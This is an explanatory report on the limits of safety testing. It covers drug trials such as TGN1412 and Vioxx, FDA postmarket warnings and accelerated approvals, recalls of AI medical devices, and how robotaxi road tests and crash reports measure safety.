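TGN1412 was an antibody that the company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases by stimulating T cells, a type of immune cell. The contract research company Parexel first gave it to people on 13 March 2006, in a unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by doctors who treated the volunteers, describes the outcome.

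Eight healthy men took part, six on the drug and two on a placebo. Staff gave the infusions ten minutes apart. The first severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion, when most or all of the men had already received their dose. Within 16 hours, all six men on the drug were critically ill with a cytokine storm, a runaway immune reaction that damaged their lungs and kidneys. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

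The starting dose was far too high. Researchers had calculated it as a fraction of the dose they expected to be harmless, a method that "proved dangerously wrong", according to *TGN1412*, a review of the case. Later analysis found that the dose occupied about 90% of the drug's targets in the body. A safe first dose of such a drug typically occupies well under 10%, according to *First in human dose calculation of a single-chain bispecific antibody targeting glioma*. Tests in monkeys had not revealed the danger, and scientists later attributed this partly to differences between human and monkey T cells, according to *Living in LALA land?*.

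The short intervals between infusions then increased the harm. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) found that neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee had questioned the intervals. Both had approved the trial even though the company had identified a cytokine storm as a possible but unlikely reaction.

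Part of the staged design did work. Parexel planned to enrol 32 people in groups of eight and give 24 of them the drug. The regulator suspended the trial the day after the first six received it, so the remaining 18 never did. But if staff had treated one man and waited a day, they could have spared the other five as well.

The British government's expert group recommended this precaution for similar trials, according to Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*. The Royal Statistical Society wanted researchers to justify the wait between participants, the size of each dose increase and the delay before laboratory results arrive. Moving to the next participant or dose is safe only if enough time has passed for harm from the previous one to appear and for staff to notice it.

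Waiting a day would not reveal a harm that builds up over repeated doses. In 2016 a healthy volunteer died in a French trial of another drug, BIA 10-2474. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* notes that the death came in the part of the trial that tested multiple doses. European regulators had written their first guideline on first-in-human trials after TGN1412, and they revised it after this death. EMA's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017) covers stopping criteria, continuous review of safety data and rules for moving to the next dose.

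### What 1,500 patients can reveal

A company applying for approval combines the exposure from all its trials. ICH's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), known as E1, states how much exposure regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States normally expect. It applies to drugs that people take for more than six months for non-life-threatening conditions.

Under the guideline, about 1,500 people are expected to have taken the drug for any length of time, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. The following table gives the chance that each group includes at least one case of a side effect, if the effect can appear within the time that group took the drug.

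| People on the drug | Side effect in 1 person in 100 | In 1 in 1,000 | In 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500, any duration | Over 99.9% | 78% | 14% |
| 600 for six months | 99.8% | 45% | 6% |
| 300 for six months | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 100 for a year | 63% | 10% | 1% |

ICH expects trials to give a good picture of side effects that about 1% of patients experience within three months, but does not expect them to characterise effects that occur in fewer than one patient in 1,000. A trial programme may well include one case of such a rare effect, but a single case is weak evidence of how often the effect occurs or whether the drug caused it.

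Side effects that take a long time to appear are much harder to detect than those that appear quickly. If 100 patients take a drug for a year without a particular serious reaction, the true frequency of that reaction could still be 3%, by the rule of three. The guideline accepts so few patients because the available information, which it describes as incomplete, suggested that most side effects first appear within a few months.

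Regulators may ask for a larger or longer study if animal tests or related drugs suggest a delayed harm, or if the drug's benefit is small or uncertain. They may also accept less when other evidence will follow. At the time of the guideline, Japan accepted as few as 500 patients for some drugs because it required surveillance after approval.

### Why trial evidence is easier to interpret

Patients have heart attacks, headaches and infections whether or not they take a new drug. A *control group*, which receives a placebo or another treatment, shows how often such events happen without the new drug. ICH considers a placebo the most informative comparison. A trial that compares the new drug with another cannot directly measure the background rate, and without a control group it is harder still to tell what caused an event. Much of the long-term data comes from studies with no control group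 running at the same time, so the evidence on slow harms is limited and comes from weaker study designs.

Even with a control group, a modest increase in a common illness is hard to detect. If 1% of untreated patients have a heart attack in a year and a drug raises the figure to 1.5%, a trial would need about 7,700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial programme of the size in E1 would probably miss this increase, even though it amounts to one extra heart attack for every 200 patients who take the drug.

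*Random assignment* makes the groups comparable, even in ways that nobody has thought to measure. If doctors chose who received the drug, they might give it to the sickest patients, or to the healthiest.

Random assignment was useful even in the TGN1412 trial, which had only eight men. One of the first four and one of the last four were to receive the placebo, so there were 16 possible assignments. If something unrelated to the drug, such as contaminated food, had made six of the men ill, the chance that they were exactly the six on the drug would have been at most one in 16.

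Researchers also decide before a trial which outcomes to measure and how to analyse them. Otherwise they could pick whichever results looked best. Checking many outcomes also makes false alarms more likely. If a harmless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to cause each of 20 unrelated problems, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. But safety monitoring can't be limited to a fixed list, because researchers still have to record harms that nobody predicted.

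Many trials have a *data safety monitoring board*, a group of experts, usually independent of the company, who review results during the trial. The board's instructions can be precise. In *Dietary supplementation with Bifidobacterium longum subsp. infantis*, a protocol for testing a bacterial supplement in breastfed babies, three babies receive each dose and two receive a placebo. If any of the three has an adverse event such as fever or vomiting, the dose stops rising and five more babies join at the same level. The dose rises again only if no adverse events occur in the new group; otherwise it goes back down.

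Some reviewers are less independent. In *Two randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, dose-escalation phase 1 studies evaluating BTH1677*, the group that approved each dose increase consisted of the lead investigator and three people from the company Biothera.

Few technology pilots have a control group or random assignment. Most compare their results with records from other places, years or users, which may differ in ways that affect safety. An operator with both automated and human-driven taxis could make a fairer comparison by randomly assigning ride requests between them within the same area and hours. Independent monitoring boards are also rare. Requirements to report harm are more common, and British road pilots have them, but collision reports do not show how many collisions would have happened anyway.

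Drug developers must tell the FDA about serious side effects during a trial, but one company's findings may not help another. The Royal Statistical Society therefore urged regulators to create a way for companies to share data on serious reactions in first trials. Researchers could then better estimate risk before choosing a starting dose.

### Blind spots

Researchers decide in advance who may take part in a trial. The TGN1412 and DNDI-6148 trials enrolled only healthy men. Exclusions protect vulnerable people and make the results easier to interpret, but doctors may later prescribe the drug to people the trial would have excluded. If a trial excludes patients with kidney disease, none of them receive the drug in it, so the rule of three gives no upper bound for that group, however many other patients took part.

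Trials can also be short for each patient even when development is slow. Clinical development took ten years in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), but that includes recruitment and the time between trials. Of the 110 patients who received BI 905711 on its own, 89 took it for less than three months and only seven for six months or more. A drug that causes harm after two years of use could pass every phase without anyone detecting that harm.

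Trials provide much less evidence about drug interactions, because few participants take any particular combination of drugs. If 2% of the 1,500 people in a trial programme also take a certain blood thinner, only 30 people have taken the two drugs together. If none of them has a bad reaction, the upper bound on the rate of bad reactions is about 10%. Researchers can test a combination on purpose, as the rosuvastatin trial did, but they cannot test every combination that patients will use.

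Trials may also measure a *surrogate outcome*, which stands in for the result that matters to patients. For example, a trial may measure blood pressure instead of strokes, because blood pressure changes within weeks. The drug might lower blood pressure but damage the heart in another way, and a trial that ends after a few weeks would probably miss the damage. ICH lists reliance on a surrogate as one reason to require a larger safety database, because the size of the benefit is then uncertain.

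### Whether safety is only a by-product

Clinical trials are in some ways a poor model for safety pilots. Companies design phase 3 trials to show that a drug works, and they usually choose the number of patients needed to detect that benefit. They make no such calculation for most side effects. Under E1, trials may need enough patients to detect a specified increase in illness or death, but only where there is already reason to worry about one.

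The objection is much weaker for phase 1, where tolerability determines whether researchers can raise the dose at all. The need to show benefit also doesn't always determine how many patients a company must study. E1 notes that tests of benefit may "occasionally" need more patients or longer observation than its safety requirements do, which implies that for long-term drugs the safety requirements are often more demanding.

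*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies going back to the 1960s, attributed about 77% of failures in clinical trials to biological causes, mostly lack of benefit or poor safety. Because that figure combines the two, it cannot show how often trials stopped a dangerous drug. Several of the review's authors belong to organisations that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing, although they registered their methods in advance.

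Regulators also need evidence of benefit to decide how much risk to accept, so a trial that recorded only side effects would be less useful for deciding whether to approve a treatment.

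## How often drug and medical device approvals were later changed

The FDA rarely withdraws a new drug for safety reasons, but it often issues a serious warning after approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the agency approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and FDA safety communications as *postmarket safety events*. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one.

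The 123 events consisted of 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications. Among drugs with at least one event, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and a quarter had their first event more than six years after approval.

### Which drugs had more events

Some groups of drugs had higher rates of safety events, according to the summary of results in Modest's *Postmarketing adverse effects of drugs* (2017). Within ten years of approval, 60% of psychiatric drugs had a safety event, compared with 21% of drugs for cancer and blood diseases. Biologics, which are medicines made from living cells, had 1.9 times the event rate of conventional drugs.

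Drugs that the FDA approved within 60 days of its legal deadline had 1.9 times the event rate of others, possibly because reviewers under time pressure missed problems. Drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence, had 2.2 times the rate. But only 28 drugs were in that group, and the data are consistent with a ratio anywhere from about 1.2 to 4.2.

Review speed alone doesn't explain the pattern, since drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer events than average. KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* reports the researchers' guess that some applications contain clearer evidence of safety.

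### Newer drugs

*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) extended the count to 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. Over a median of 12.1 years, the FDA took safety action on 130 drugs, or 23%. This lower figure is weak evidence of improvement because safety problems had only about five years to emerge in the most recent drugs.

A 2007 law gave the FDA more power to require studies and label changes after approval. Drugs approved before and after it took effect can be compared more fairly over their first five years after approval. In that period, 21% of the earlier drugs had a safety action, compared with 14% of the later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the drugs that had a safety action in that period, the median time to the first one fell from 3.1 years to 1.8.

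Among drugs approved since late 2013, conventional drugs had their first safety action sooner than biologics, the reverse of what the 2017 study would suggest. Orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, took about eight times as long as others to reach a first action. The researchers attributed this to how few patients take them, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*. A drug with no safety actions may therefore be safe, or it may have had too few users for problems to appear.

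### Why withdrawals and warnings need separate counts

A withdrawal ends all use of a drug, whereas a boxed warning leaves it on sale and alerts doctors to a specific danger or to patients they should avoid treating. A safety communication may only announce a newly recognised risk. The 32% in Downing's study covers drugs with any of these three outcomes. Only 1.4% of the drugs were withdrawn, so the 32% is more than twenty times the share that proved too dangerous to sell.

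The total also depends heavily on which warnings researchers include. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) counted ordinary additions to the "warnings and precautions" part of the label as well as more serious actions. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* included even more kinds of label change. Both papers reported a total of 69%, although very few of the drugs left the market.

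| Drugs studied | Ordinary label warnings counted? | Share with any event | Share withdrawn for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222 new drugs, 2001–2010 | No | 32% | 1.4% |
| 560 new drugs, 2001–2019 | No | 23% | 1.4% |
| 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | Yes | 69% | 3.8% |
| Orphan drugs, 1999–2018 | Yes | 69% | 0% |

If the orphan drug study had counted only withdrawals, suspensions and boxed warnings, its figure would have been 14.5% instead of 69%. Most of those boxed warnings strengthened an existing one. The only suspension was of Iclusig, a cancer drug that caused life-threatening blood clots. It returned to the market after two months because its benefits outweighed the risk for a narrower group of patients.

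### Vioxx and the problem of common harms

Vioxx (rofecoxib) was a painkiller that Merck designed to be easier on the stomach than older drugs. The FDA approved it in May 1999. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after millions of people had taken it, because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

The first strong sign of danger came in 2000 from VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Heart attacks were several times as common on Vioxx as on naproxen, an older painkiller. But the trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck argued that naproxen prevented them. The FDA added the findings to the label in 2002, and the drug stayed on sale.

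A later trial, APPROVe, settled the question, although Merck designed it to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. About 2,600 patients received either the drug or a placebo. Those on Vioxx had 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients per year, compared with 0.78 for those on the placebo, or roughly one extra event a year for every 140 people who took the drug.

Such a harm is common by the standards of drug safety, yet a normal trial programme could easily miss it. At the rates seen in APPROVe, the roughly 100 people who typically take a long-term drug for a full year before approval would have had 1.5 events instead of 0.8, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A trial would need to follow about 3,400 patients in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

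Doctors' reports of side effects were also unlikely to expose the problem. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who sees one has little reason to suspect a painkiller. A rare and distinctive illness is much easier to connect with a drug. Raptiva, a psoriasis drug and one of the three withdrawals in Downing's study, left the market because it increased the risk of a rare, fatal brain infection. Monitoring after approval is therefore best at finding unusual harms, and may miss a modest increase in a common disease even when that increase harms far more people.

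In 2005 the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Vioxx was approved too early to appear in Downing's study, but the study includes Bextra, a similar painkiller that was also withdrawn because of cardiovascular risk.

### Accelerated approval

*Accelerated approval* lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition on early evidence while it runs further trials to confirm the benefit. The FDA created the scheme in 1992, during the HIV/AIDS crisis. The early evidence is usually a surrogate outcome, such as a shrinking tumour, that the agency considers "reasonably likely" to predict that patients will live longer or feel better. If the confirmatory trial succeeds, the drug gets full approval. If it fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval or ask the company to give it up.

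This drug rule is the closest to a provisional approval that a company must later justify. But unlike a pilot, it doesn't cap the number of people exposed, so a company can sell the drug to every eligible patient in the country from the first day.

Accelerated approvals are often based on limited evidence. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) examined the main trials behind 133 cancer approvals that the FDA had since confirmed or withdrawn. The median trial had 130 patients, and about two-thirds of the trials had no comparison group. If none of 130 patients has a particular side effect, its true frequency could still be over 2%.

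Three recent counts give similar results. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* covers every accelerated approval through the end of 2024. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (Ronnebaum, 2026) continues through the end of 2025 but leaves out vaccines, blood products, and gene and cell therapies. Each counts a drug once for every disease it has accelerated approval to treat, so a drug withdrawn for one disease may still be sold for another use.

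| Accelerated approvals | Confirmed | Withdrawn | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 344, 1992–2024 | 55% | 13% | 32% |
| Most types of drug, 1992–2025 | 60% | 14% | 26% |
| 167 for cancer, 1992–2022 | 61% | 19% | 20% |

Among the approvals that have reached a decision, roughly one in five ended in withdrawal. The rate may well be higher among those still undecided. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that the most beneficial cancer drugs tend to complete their confirmatory trials soonest, and recommends treating a delay as a warning sign.

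Few withdrawals were due to newly discovered dangers. In Ronnebaum's count, 8% of all accelerated approvals were withdrawn because the drug showed no benefit, 3% because nobody ran the confirmatory trial, and 2% because of safety. Patients who took an ineffective drug still faced its side effects and may have missed a better treatment.

#### How long confirmation takes

Confirming a drug's benefit after accelerated approval typically takes three to four years. Ronnebaum found that the median time to full approval fell from 46 months in 1992–2014 to 34 months in 2015–2025. Some of that drop may not be real, because recent drugs with slow trials haven't finished them and so aren't counted. For drugs given accelerated approval in 2021–2025, companies expect to finish their trials in a median of 47 months, which is no faster than before.

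*The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* (Dardouri and DiStefano, 2026) found 24 overdue trial requirements in January 2026. The median delay was 4.6 months, but seven were more than a year late and one was almost five years late. One overdue trial involved a lung cancer drug that about 35,000 Americans were eligible to take.

A drug is harder to test once it is on sale, because patients who can get it from their own doctor have little reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo. In Tibau's study, a quarter of the confirmatory trials had not begun when the FDA granted accelerated approval. Among approvals that the FDA later withdrew, the median time to withdrawal was 7.3 years if the trial had not begun by approval, compared with 3.8 years if it was already under way. A 2022 law allows the FDA to require that the trial begin before approval, which seems the most useful reform for any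 regulator that issues provisional permits.

The same law let the FDA remove a drug more quickly against the company's wishes, according to Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*. Companies have formally contested a withdrawal only three times. The FDA needed 11 months to remove Avastin as a breast cancer treatment and 30 months to remove Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. Under the new law, it removed Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, in seven months.

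The number of withdrawals also depends on how actively the regulator enforces its requirements. The FDA withdrew six accelerated approvals for cancer drugs between 1999 and 2021, and has withdrawn 25 since then. The increase came after the agency began to review old approvals whose trials had failed or never finished, so the low withdrawal rate in earlier decades partly reflected a lack of enforcement.

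#### What full approval means in practice

The FDA can confirm an accelerated approval without evidence that the drug extends survival. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* looked at 90 accelerated approvals for cancer from 2012 to 2020. The FDA had confirmed 51 of them, but researchers found evidence of longer survival for only 27 of the 90. Confirmatory trials sometimes rely on a surrogate outcome again. There are also less worrying explanations. For example, patients in the comparison group may switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which hides its effect on survival.

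The approval process can depart a long way from its written rules, as it did with the gene therapy Elevidys. The FDA granted Elevidys accelerated approval in 2023 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. In the confirmatory trial, treated children improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and those on a placebo by 1.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The FDA still gave the drug full approval for children who could walk and extended its accelerated approval to those who could not. Parents had argued that gains on other measures, such as the time a child takes to stand up, mattered to them.

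Several patients then died of liver failure. The FDA bypassed its usual withdrawal procedure and demanded that the manufacturer, Sarepta, stop shipping the drug. After families protested, the agency allowed treatment to resume for patients who could walk. A regulator may find it very hard to withdraw a provisional approval once people with no good alternative depend on the treatment.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

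Medical devices that use AI often reach the market with less testing than drugs. In the United States, nearly all of them go through *510(k) clearance*, which requires the manufacturer to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not require a trial in patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* puts the total on the market by 2026 at 1,357, and more than three-quarters of them are for radiology.

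A manufacturer can recall a device without removing it from use, for example by correcting the software or changing the instructions. A recall is therefore often closer to a new drug warning than to a withdrawal. Two studies have counted recalls among AI devices.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices, or 6.3%, by November 2024. Those 60 devices had 182 recalls in total, 109 of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route.

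Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 43 recalled devices out of 903 (4.8%) up to August 2024. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, or about 15 months. Manufacturers launched many of these devices only recently, so the data can't yet include problems that take five or ten years to emerge, and the median will probably rise.

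Both studies linked recalls with a lack of clinical testing, but their estimates of the link's strength differ. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. In Ren's data, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one. That gap shrank when the researchers adjusted for other differences between the devices. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty around each estimate was far larger than the difference between them.

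Many AI devices include hardware, so some of their recalls probably had nothing to do with the AI. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, but for only 2.1% of standalone software.

Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee's study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push such companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that their products are in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault, but neither study measured how often hospitals used each device. Neither count includes problems that companies fixed in software updates without calling them recalls.

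### Weak trials or effective monitoring

The finding that a third of new drugs later have a safety event could reflect weak trials, effective monitoring or both. Joseph Ross, one of Downing's co-authors, told The Hospitalist in *Postmarket safety events common in FDA-approved drugs* that the safety communications showed the FDA was following new drugs well, but also that persistently faster evaluation could put patients at risk.

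If weak trials explain the later problems, products approved on weaker evidence should have more of them. The higher event rate for drugs with accelerated approval fits this, as does the link between AI device recalls and a lack of clinical studies. The timing of device recalls is also suggestive, because a modest trial in a few hospitals should catch faults that appear within months of launch, especially measurement errors.

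The reason to keep monitoring after approval is that some harms are too rare to show up in trials of ordinary size. To rule out a side effect that occurs in more than one patient in 10,000, a trial would need about 30,000 people on the drug. Requiring such a trial for every drug would delay useful treatments for years.

More warnings can also result from checking more closely for safety problems. The FDA ordered safety analyses as part of the confirmatory trials for 13 of the 52 cancer drugs in Mooghali's study. Twelve of those 13 later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for the analyses because it already had concerns, but a regulator that never asked for them would have recorded fewer problems.

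The overall rate therefore isn't enough to tell which of the two explanations is right. That would require checking whether a feasible trial could have revealed the harm in each serious event, as Caleb Alexander, a drug safety researcher at Johns Hopkins, suggested to KFF Health News in 2017. Vioxx would count as a failure of both the trials and the monitoring, because a larger and longer comparison with a placebo would have exposed the risk, and four years passed between the first strong signal and the withdrawal. Raptiva's harm looks more like one that only wide use could reveal.

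The delay before the first event matters as much as the rate of events. The median was 4.2 years, which is a long time for a drug to be on unrestricted sale. The harm done in those years depends on how many people took the drug and how badly it hurt them, but neither Downing's study nor Doernberg's includes the number of patients. A warning about a drug with 500 users therefore has the same weight in their figures as one about a drug with five million.

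## What robotaxi road tests measure

California is the only US state that makes companies complete a set number of test miles before they can run driverless cars commercially, as the law firm Sidley noted in *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*. Regulators and researchers also judge robotaxis by disengagements, collision reports, simulation and the companies' safety cases. All of this evidence can mislead, and most of it comes from the companies.

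### California's permits

The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which includes commercial service. Under the rules the state adopted on 28 April 2026, the minimum mileage depends on the type of vehicle.

| Vehicle | Test miles with a safety driver | Test miles without one | Total before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
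| Light | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Heavy (over 10,000 pounds) | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1 million |

According to Covington, only 200,000 of the million test miles for heavy vehicles have to be in California, so a truck company can do most of its testing in states such as Texas. Companies must also submit a safety case, and they need a modified permit before making any of the seven changes on the state's list.

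A company with a DMV permit needs a separate permit from the California Public Utilities Commission to run a taxi service. The 2026 rules did not change the commission's requirements. The commission set up its programme in 2018 and expanded it in 2020. Its pilot permits let companies carry passengers for free, and its deployment permits let them charge fares. The commission issues both kinds for vehicles with and without a safety driver.

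A 50,000-mile road test can expose a very dangerous car. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, estimates that human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles on ordinary streets in the cities it serves. A car with the same rate would have an 83% chance of completing the test without an injury crash. The chance would be 39% for a car with five times that rate and 2% for a car with 20 times that rate. Proving a low death rate would take hundreds of millions of miles, according to a RAND calculation that is the usual objection to mileage rules.

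Test miles also vary in difficulty. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.7 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.5 in Los Angeles, so 50,000 miles in San Francisco is a much harder test than the same distance in Los Angeles.

The leading companies have driven far more than the minimum. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used state data from San Francisco, where Waymo had reported about a million driverless pilot miles. Cruise had reported half a million pilot miles and about a quarter of a million deployment miles. Despite this mileage, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023.

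### What a safety driver hides

For years, the best-known figure from California's tests was disengagements per mile. Companies had to report a disengagement when the technology failed or when safety required the driver to take over, but they decided for themselves which takeovers qualified. Suppose two companies test identical cars over the same distance and each records 100 takeovers. If one reports all of them and the other reports only the 20 that simulations show prevented a collision, the second company's car appears five times as reliable.

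A company can also improve its disengagement figure by choosing easy streets or by telling its drivers to wait longer before they intervene. Waiting longer makes the test more dangerous, so a public ranking by disengagements gives companies an incentive to test less safely. According to the California DMV, the 2026 rules focus on other measures, including system failures, hard braking and immobilisations, in which a car stops and cannot continue. These depend less on the safety driver's judgement, although hard braking is sometimes the right response.

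Collision rates from supervised tests have a different problem, because they measure the software and the driver together. If the software needs help once every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one of those moments in 100, the car crashes once every 100,000 miles. If developers then improve the software until it needs help only once every 10,000 miles, but the driver grows bored and misses one moment in five, the car crashes once every 50,000 miles. The crash rate has doubled even though the software needs help a tenth as often, and neither rate shows how the software would perform alone.

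In San Francisco, self-driving cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers did, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*. That is roughly what one would expect if attentive safety drivers were preventing many of the software's mistakes.

Safety drivers also affect which crashes appear in the record, because they can stop their own car from hitting something but can do little about a car approaching from behind. *Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of California's early reports, covered 12 collisions, all low-speed rear-end or side-swipe crashes near intersections. The automated car was at fault in only one. Supervised cars could produce this pattern even with poor software, so the pattern by itself doesn't show that the software drives well.

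### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been watching television on her phone, according to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different times. Each time it changed the classification, it disregarded her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking and had programmed its own software to wait a second before braking hard, to reduce false alarms. The company relied on the driver to handle emergencies.

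Uber had relied on an inattentive driver as the last protection against a collision. It had cut the crew in each car from two people to one, and its managers rarely checked the video that showed whether drivers were watching the road. The investigators criticised this lack of supervision as well as the driver.

Counting disengagements would not have revealed that Uber's safety driver was inattentive, because a driver who isn't watching doesn't take over. Uber could have learned more by measuring how often its drivers looked away and by searching the cars' logs for pedestrians the software had misclassified, including those the cars passed without incident. A regulator that accepts a safety driver as a safeguard should ask for the same evidence.

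### Simulation and safety cases

Developers can use simulation to estimate what a car would have done if the driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators at the wheel. The only collision in which a Waymo car ran into the back of another vehicle was simulated, so it would not appear in a list of actual collisions. The other vehicle had cut in and immediately braked. The method is weak because developers have to assume how other road users would have reacted.

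Simulation can also expose unsafe software before anyone tests it in traffic. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated test episodes with Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimates 4.2 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the same system in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. They estimated 3 crashes per 1,000 miles and found that the system had only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested.

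At that rate, an unsupervised car would crash about 150 times in 50,000 miles. The estimates are convincing because the gap between Autoware and a human driver is so large. Simulation is much less reliable for judging whether a good car is slightly safer or slightly more dangerous than a person, because small errors in the simulated traffic could reverse the result. The TeraSim tests also gave the planning software perfect information about surrounding objects, so they could not test whether the car would misclassify a pedestrian.

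Waymo has used simulation to study deaths, which are too rare to measure directly. It reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its software for one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a set of crashes between human drivers can't include new kinds of crash that automation might cause.

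A safety case can bring all this evidence together. In California, it must cover at least 14 areas, and the DMV may ask outside experts to help assess it. This improves considerably on the federal government's voluntary self-assessments, in which companies tended to describe their products only in general terms, according to Covington. But the company still chooses much of the evidence and writes the argument, and people outside the review may not be able to check it because the DMV plans to bind its outside experts to confidentiality.

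### What collision reports leave out

Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, under its Standing General Order. The order covers much smaller incidents than the police usually record. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. By contrast, NHTSA estimates that human drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police.

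To compare robotaxis fairly with human drivers, researchers have to decide which robotaxi crashes would have been reported to the police if a person had been driving. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' written accounts and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, they judged 22% to be reportable or possibly reportable, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

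These accounts can mislead because the companies write them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used an AI model to classify crashes from the same federal database. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of them from the companies' accounts. Many accounts also leave out important facts. Nearly half of the crash reports that named a police agency elsewhere on the form did not mention the police in the written account.

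Jang found errors that could bias comparisons in other ways. Waymo and Cruise used different codes for a car with no driver inside, so a search for Waymo's code finds almost no Cruise crashes. Towing is a poor sign of severe damage because companies often tow a car that just can't resume driving itself. In the full database, only the automated car needed a tow in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle needed one in 159.

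Most operators do not publish their mileage, so Jang compared types of crash instead of crashes per mile. Between 2021 and 2024, single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, while for human drivers the two numbers were equal. The early California pattern therefore persists without safety drivers. But these proportions cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

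### Waymo's crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rates. The most detailed peer-reviewed study is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The researchers, who included Waymo employees, compared Waymo's rates for 11 types of crash with human drivers' rates, based on police records from the same areas. The largest improvement was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 96% lower than that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

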